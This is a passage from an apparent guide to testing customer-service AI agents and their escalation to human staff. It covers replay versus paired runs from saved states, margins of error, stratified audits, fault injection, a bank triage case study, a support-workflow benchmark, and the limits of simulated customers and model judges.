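The easiest way to test a new policy is to replay old conversations. Suppose the old refund agent asked for an order number and the customer supplied it. If the new agent asks for a photo of the damage instead, the recorded reply no longer fits. The record also doesn't show what a person would have done if the new agent had escalated to one at that point.

Replay is sound for a single decision whose inputs stay the same. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to improve the final prompt of a customer-service agent. They froze the question, the candidate answers and the grading in 200 past sessions and changed only the prompt. After each change, they examined the cases that had gone from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Over three rounds, the share of sessions with every turn right rose from 79.0% to 83.5%. Because they tuned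 the prompt on these sessions, they also kept 200 other sessions sealed for validation.

Replaying recorded user messages past a single decision can reverse a test's result. In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models in conversations with a simulated user whose requirements changed during the conversation. They picked scenarios that one model passed and another failed, then gave each model the user messages recorded with the other. Messages from the successful conversation turned 45.8% of failures into passes, and messages from the failed one turned 54.2% of passes into failures. When a model received messages from its own earlier conversation, only 3.6% of verdicts changed.

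The first two rates would be lower across all scenarios, because the experiment selected scenarios where the models differed. But averages can hide the problem. On a set of 200 tests, the pass rate was 35.0% with replay and 36.5% with live simulation.

A simulated customer can have the same weakness if its instructions come from an old conversation. For example, the simulator might be told that the customer ends up frustrated, even though the new agent would never have frustrated them. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) shows that this mismatch multiplies from turn to turn. If the simulator makes each message 1.2 times as likely as it should be, a ten-message conversation is about six times as likely as it should be.

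### Running both policies from one saved state

A better way to compare two policies is to save the state just before they diverge and continue from it once under each, as Xiao and colleagues did to test repairs. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) save the conversation, the agent's state, the state of its tools, the simulated customer's context and the random seed. If the state of the tools weren't saved, a refund issued in one branch could already appear in the other.

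Saved states also reduce the number of tokens needed to find each failure. Nakash and colleagues used them to try different customer replies from the same point in a conversation. They found 16.2 failures per 100,000 tokens with eight full conversations and four branches, compared with 13.6 with twelve full conversations.

Suppose the shop saves 200 states in which the small model is about to pass a request on. It continues each one under the current ladder and under a new one that skips the strong model. Both ladders get 150 right and 20 wrong, only the new one gets 22 right, and only the current one gets 8 right. The new ladder is therefore right on 86% and the current one on 79%. For paired results, the 95% margin of error on this difference is about

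1.96 × √(x + y − (x − y)²/n) ÷ n,

where x and y are the numbers of cases that only one ladder got right, and n is the number of pairs. With x = 22, y = 8 and n = 200, the margin is 5.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the 7-point gain. If the two ladders had handled separate groups of 200 requests, the margin would have been 7.4 points and the same gain would have been inconclusive.

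One run per branch may not be enough, since a model can succeed once by luck. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) runs several branches for each option with the same remaining budget. It calls an error recoverable if at least half of the branches that continue from it succeed. It calls an error irreversible but avoidable if at most a quarter of the branches that continue from it succeed and at least half of the branches that undo it succeed. It labels all other cases ambiguous, which is useful because those cases shouldn't decide a design.

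Builders should also avoid comparing ladders only on the cases each one sent to a person, because each ladder selected those cases itself. A ladder that sends only the hardest requests would make its reviewers look worse. In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) had two versions of a model do household tasks in a text simulation. One version reached a point two actions from success about six times as often as the other. They let both versions finish from copies of the same states and counted runs that never reached that point as failures. When they left those runs out, one of their main estimates changed sign, though with wide uncertainty.

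Paired runs need a simulated customer for any later messages, because a real customer can't continue the same conversation separately with both systems. The live launch uses real customers instead, assigning them at random to the old or new system. After their own launch, Wu and colleagues reported accuracy of 89.52% for the new system and 79.00% for the old one in equally large samples of real sessions. Without random assignment, part of such a difference can come from one system receiving easier requests.

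### Auditing cases that nobody passed on

The random sample of kept decisions recommended earlier gives the shop an estimate of its false acceptance rate. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is now the error rate and n the size of the sample. If 7.7% of kept results are wrong, a sample of 100 estimates the rate to within about 5 points either way, and a sample of 1,000 to within about 1.7. At $5 a review, the samples cost $500 and $5,000. The smaller one could reveal that errors have tripled, but could easily miss a rise from 8% to 11%. At a review rate of 1%, the shop would need about 10,000 kept decisions to collect even 100 reviews.

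Rare errors need more care because a small sample can miss them. If a sample of 100 contains no mistaken payments over $1,000, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The shop can get more from the same number of reviews by sampling separately within bands of confidence. Suppose 70% of kept decisions have high confidence and 30% have low confidence. Reviewers check 100 from each band and find two errors in the first and 21 in the second. The overall rate is

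0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 21% = 7.7%,

with a margin of 3.1 points, compared with 3.7 for a simple random sample of 200. Without the weights, the estimate would be 11.5%, because the sample contains too many low-confidence decisions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that this method works even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, since they serve only to divide the cases into groups. The selection within each group still has to be random.

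Reviewers should decide each case before they see the agent's answer, or they may simply approve it. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), an audit of 1,000 publications from a collection of 19,405, the reviewer saw the source text but not the AI's labels or reasons.

Reviewers' errors can also distort the result. If a reviewer is wrong on 3% of yes-or-no decisions, regardless of what the agent decided, a true error rate of 7.7% will look like about 10%. Most of the difference comes from correct decisions that the reviewer marks as wrong, so a second person should check the apparent errors.

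### Breaking each fallback path on purpose

An important fault may take months to occur on its own. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that many faults are too rare, timing-dependent or dangerous to observe in a live system, so testers have to introduce them. Engineers call this chaos engineering when they apply it to whole systems, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces it to tools that Netflix built to cause failures in its own services.

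The refund shop could run these tests on a copy of its system that can't move real money:

| Fault | How to create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The strong model is absent | Block its address; in a second test, delay its answers past the time limit | Small refunds follow the outage rule, and large ones wait |
| The staff queue is full | Send in cases faster than staff can decide them | Large refunds stay in the queue, and customers learn how long they will wait |
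| The strong model and the staff are both absent | Block the model outside working hours | The agent saves its work, pays nothing and tells the customer the request is open |
| A payment succeeds but the confirmation is lost | Have the test payment service pay and then return no answer | The refund's identifying key prevents a second payment |

Tests should inject each fault in more than one pattern. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) uses permanent, transient and intermittent faults, with a mix based on incidents in 1,774 software repositories. Intermittent faults can keep a trigger that counts consecutive failures from firing. If a tool works on every third call, an agent that escalates after three failures in a row will never escalate. A second limit, on total failures, would make it escalate.

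A test of a full queue should include customers who come back. Staff at the shop can decide 50 cases an hour and receive 47. If 10% of all cases lead to another contact, the total rises to 47/0.9, or about 52 an hour, and the queue keeps growing. *RehearsalBench* (2026) includes this effect in a simulated contact center built from two banks' call records. The records show when calls arrived, how long staff spent on them, how many staff were on duty and how long callers waited before hanging up. The simulator uses these records to estimate how often people call again. A shop should use its own records, since one bank's data dates from 2001 to 2003.

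Five components can fail in ten pairs, so a builder may not be able to test them all. The builder should start with pairs that share a provider, a login system or code. The pass condition should also cover the result, because an agent can get through a fault without an error message and still issue the wrong refund.

### A bank's triage agent

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner et al., 2026) describes tests of an agent at the British bank NatWest. The agent questions customers who report a suspicious payment and classifies each case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive. If a separate model detects a reason to end the automated chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable, it directs the customer to a more suitable channel.

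The bank had no labeled chats to test on, so the team built simulated customers from phone transcripts and past case records. In about 3,000 simulated cases, the agent classified cases up to 30.6% more accurately than the bank's old phone menu. When the bank's experts played the customers, the average improvement was 16.0%. The two tests may have used different cases and models, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the simulated figure alone.

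The team used a set of trigger phrases for handoffs and reported precision and recall above 90% in every key scenario. Precision is the share of handoffs that were necessary, and recall is the share of necessary handoffs that the system made. These are good results for customers who express their need in recognizable words, but they don't show how the system treats a vulnerable customer who gives no such signal, or whether the specialist team solved the problem after a handoff.

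Precision also depends on the share of test cases that need a handoff. Suppose half do, and the system catches 90% of them and wrongly hands over 10% of the others. Its precision is 90%. If only 50 of 1,000 real customers need a handoff, the same system hands over 45 of them and 95 others, and its precision falls to 32%. Atreya and colleagues don't report what share of their test cases needed a handoff, so a bank with limited specialist staff couldn't predict its workload from these figures.

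### A benchmark of customer-support workflows

Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*. Their team at Dialpad, a business communications company, extracted common procedures from about 350,000 customer-service transcripts and turned them into 500 scenarios with simulated customers and tools. They tested 17 models on these scenarios, and five language models judged every conversation. One judge, GPT-5, was also one of the models tested.

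Each judge chose one of five outcomes: success, partial success, failure, a correct transfer to a person, or a correct statement that the request was out of scope. A correct transfer can pass, just as a solved request can, but the agent must also score at least 4 out of 5 for following the procedure and for respecting its limits, make no false claim to have completed an action, and pass a set of automatic checks. An agent that skips a required identity check before a transfer can fail even if the transfer was right.

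This is a sensible way to score escalation, because it doesn't reward an agent for keeping a case it can't solve. But it doesn't test what happens after the transfer, because the conversation ends there. If the scenario has no transfer tool, the agent only has to announce the transfer. A builder should also report transfers separately from solved requests, since they create very different amounts of work for staff.

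GPT-5.4 ranked first with all five judges, but its pass rate ranged from 33.8% to 58.6% depending on the judge. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict 84.2% of the time on average. Much of that is easy agreement about weak models that usually fail. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

Automatic checks were no substitute for the judges. They confirmed that the agent had called the required tools, recovered from any call to an unavailable tool and ended the conversation. Ministral-8B passed these checks in 86.8% of scenarios, but the judges passed it in only 10.8%. The study had no human verdicts, so it could not establish which judge was most accurate. Laskar and colleagues also kept only the scenarios that GPT-5.5 could complete, which may have affected the scores.

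### Simulated customers and model judges

Simulated customers let developers repeat a test many times and find failures before real customers do. They are less reliable for predicting a success rate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start than the people did and objected less when the conversation went wrong. Tests that use them would probably set off a frustration trigger too rarely and so underestimate how many cases reach staff.

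The choice of simulator can also change test results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with tests on people in four countries, simulation made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. It was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A shop that relied on simulated customers could therefore fail to identify the callers its agent serves worst.

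Simulators also stray from their role. Nakash and colleagues had a model check more than 700 simulated airline conversations, and it judged that 28% of the ordinary simulator's messages missed the customer's purpose. The simulated customer may therefore be responsible for some of an agent's apparent failures, so a person should read a sample of the conversations before anyone changes the ladder.

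Model judges work best on narrow factual questions. In the NatWest tests, a model agreed with human experts on 79–92% of yes-or-no ratings for qualities such as compliance and factual accuracy, but on only about 60% for empathy and frustration. Guessing can reach 50% agreement, so the model would be a poor monitor of customers' feelings.

In *TurnFlow*, the judge model only extracts specific evidence from the agent's answer, and ordinary code applies the pass rule. With this setup, different models gave the same verdict in 92–96% of cases and agreed with people in 88–90%. The task was different from Dialpad's, but the results suggest that builders should ask a judge specific questions, such as "Did the agent state the refund amount?", instead of broad ones like "Was this a good conversation?"

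A builder needs more than one person to check an LLM judge, because people also disagree with each other. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), three trained annotators scored each call with the same rubric the models used. If two annotators agree on only 70% of calls, a judge that agrees with one of them on 70% may be doing as well as a person could.

### When to test again

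A ladder that passed its tests can become a bad one without anyone editing it. These events call for a new test:

| Event | Why it matters | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A changed model | Thresholds and confidence errors differ between models, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found | All measures for that step and the next |
| A changed price | If a person's decision rises from $5 to $8, the threshold for a $40 refund falls from 84.5% to 77% | The threshold calculation, then the queue test |
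| A changed tool or permission | Old repairs may fail, and a step may be able to do new damage | Fault tests and paired runs |
| A changed staffing level | With 47 cases an hour, a fall in capacity from 50 to 48 triples the average time to an hour | Queue tests |
| A changed mix of requests | The overall error rate can rise although no step has changed | An audit by type of request |
| A changed judge or simulator | Scores can move although the agent is the same | The old and new versions on the same conversations |

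The mix of requests is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the small model wrongly decides 4% of the ordinary returns and 20% of the disputed deliveries that it doesn't escalate. If disputes rise from 10% to 30% of the cases it decides, its error rate rises from 5.6% to 8.8%. The shop can detect the shift by counting request types each week, long before an audit sample of 100 would reveal it.
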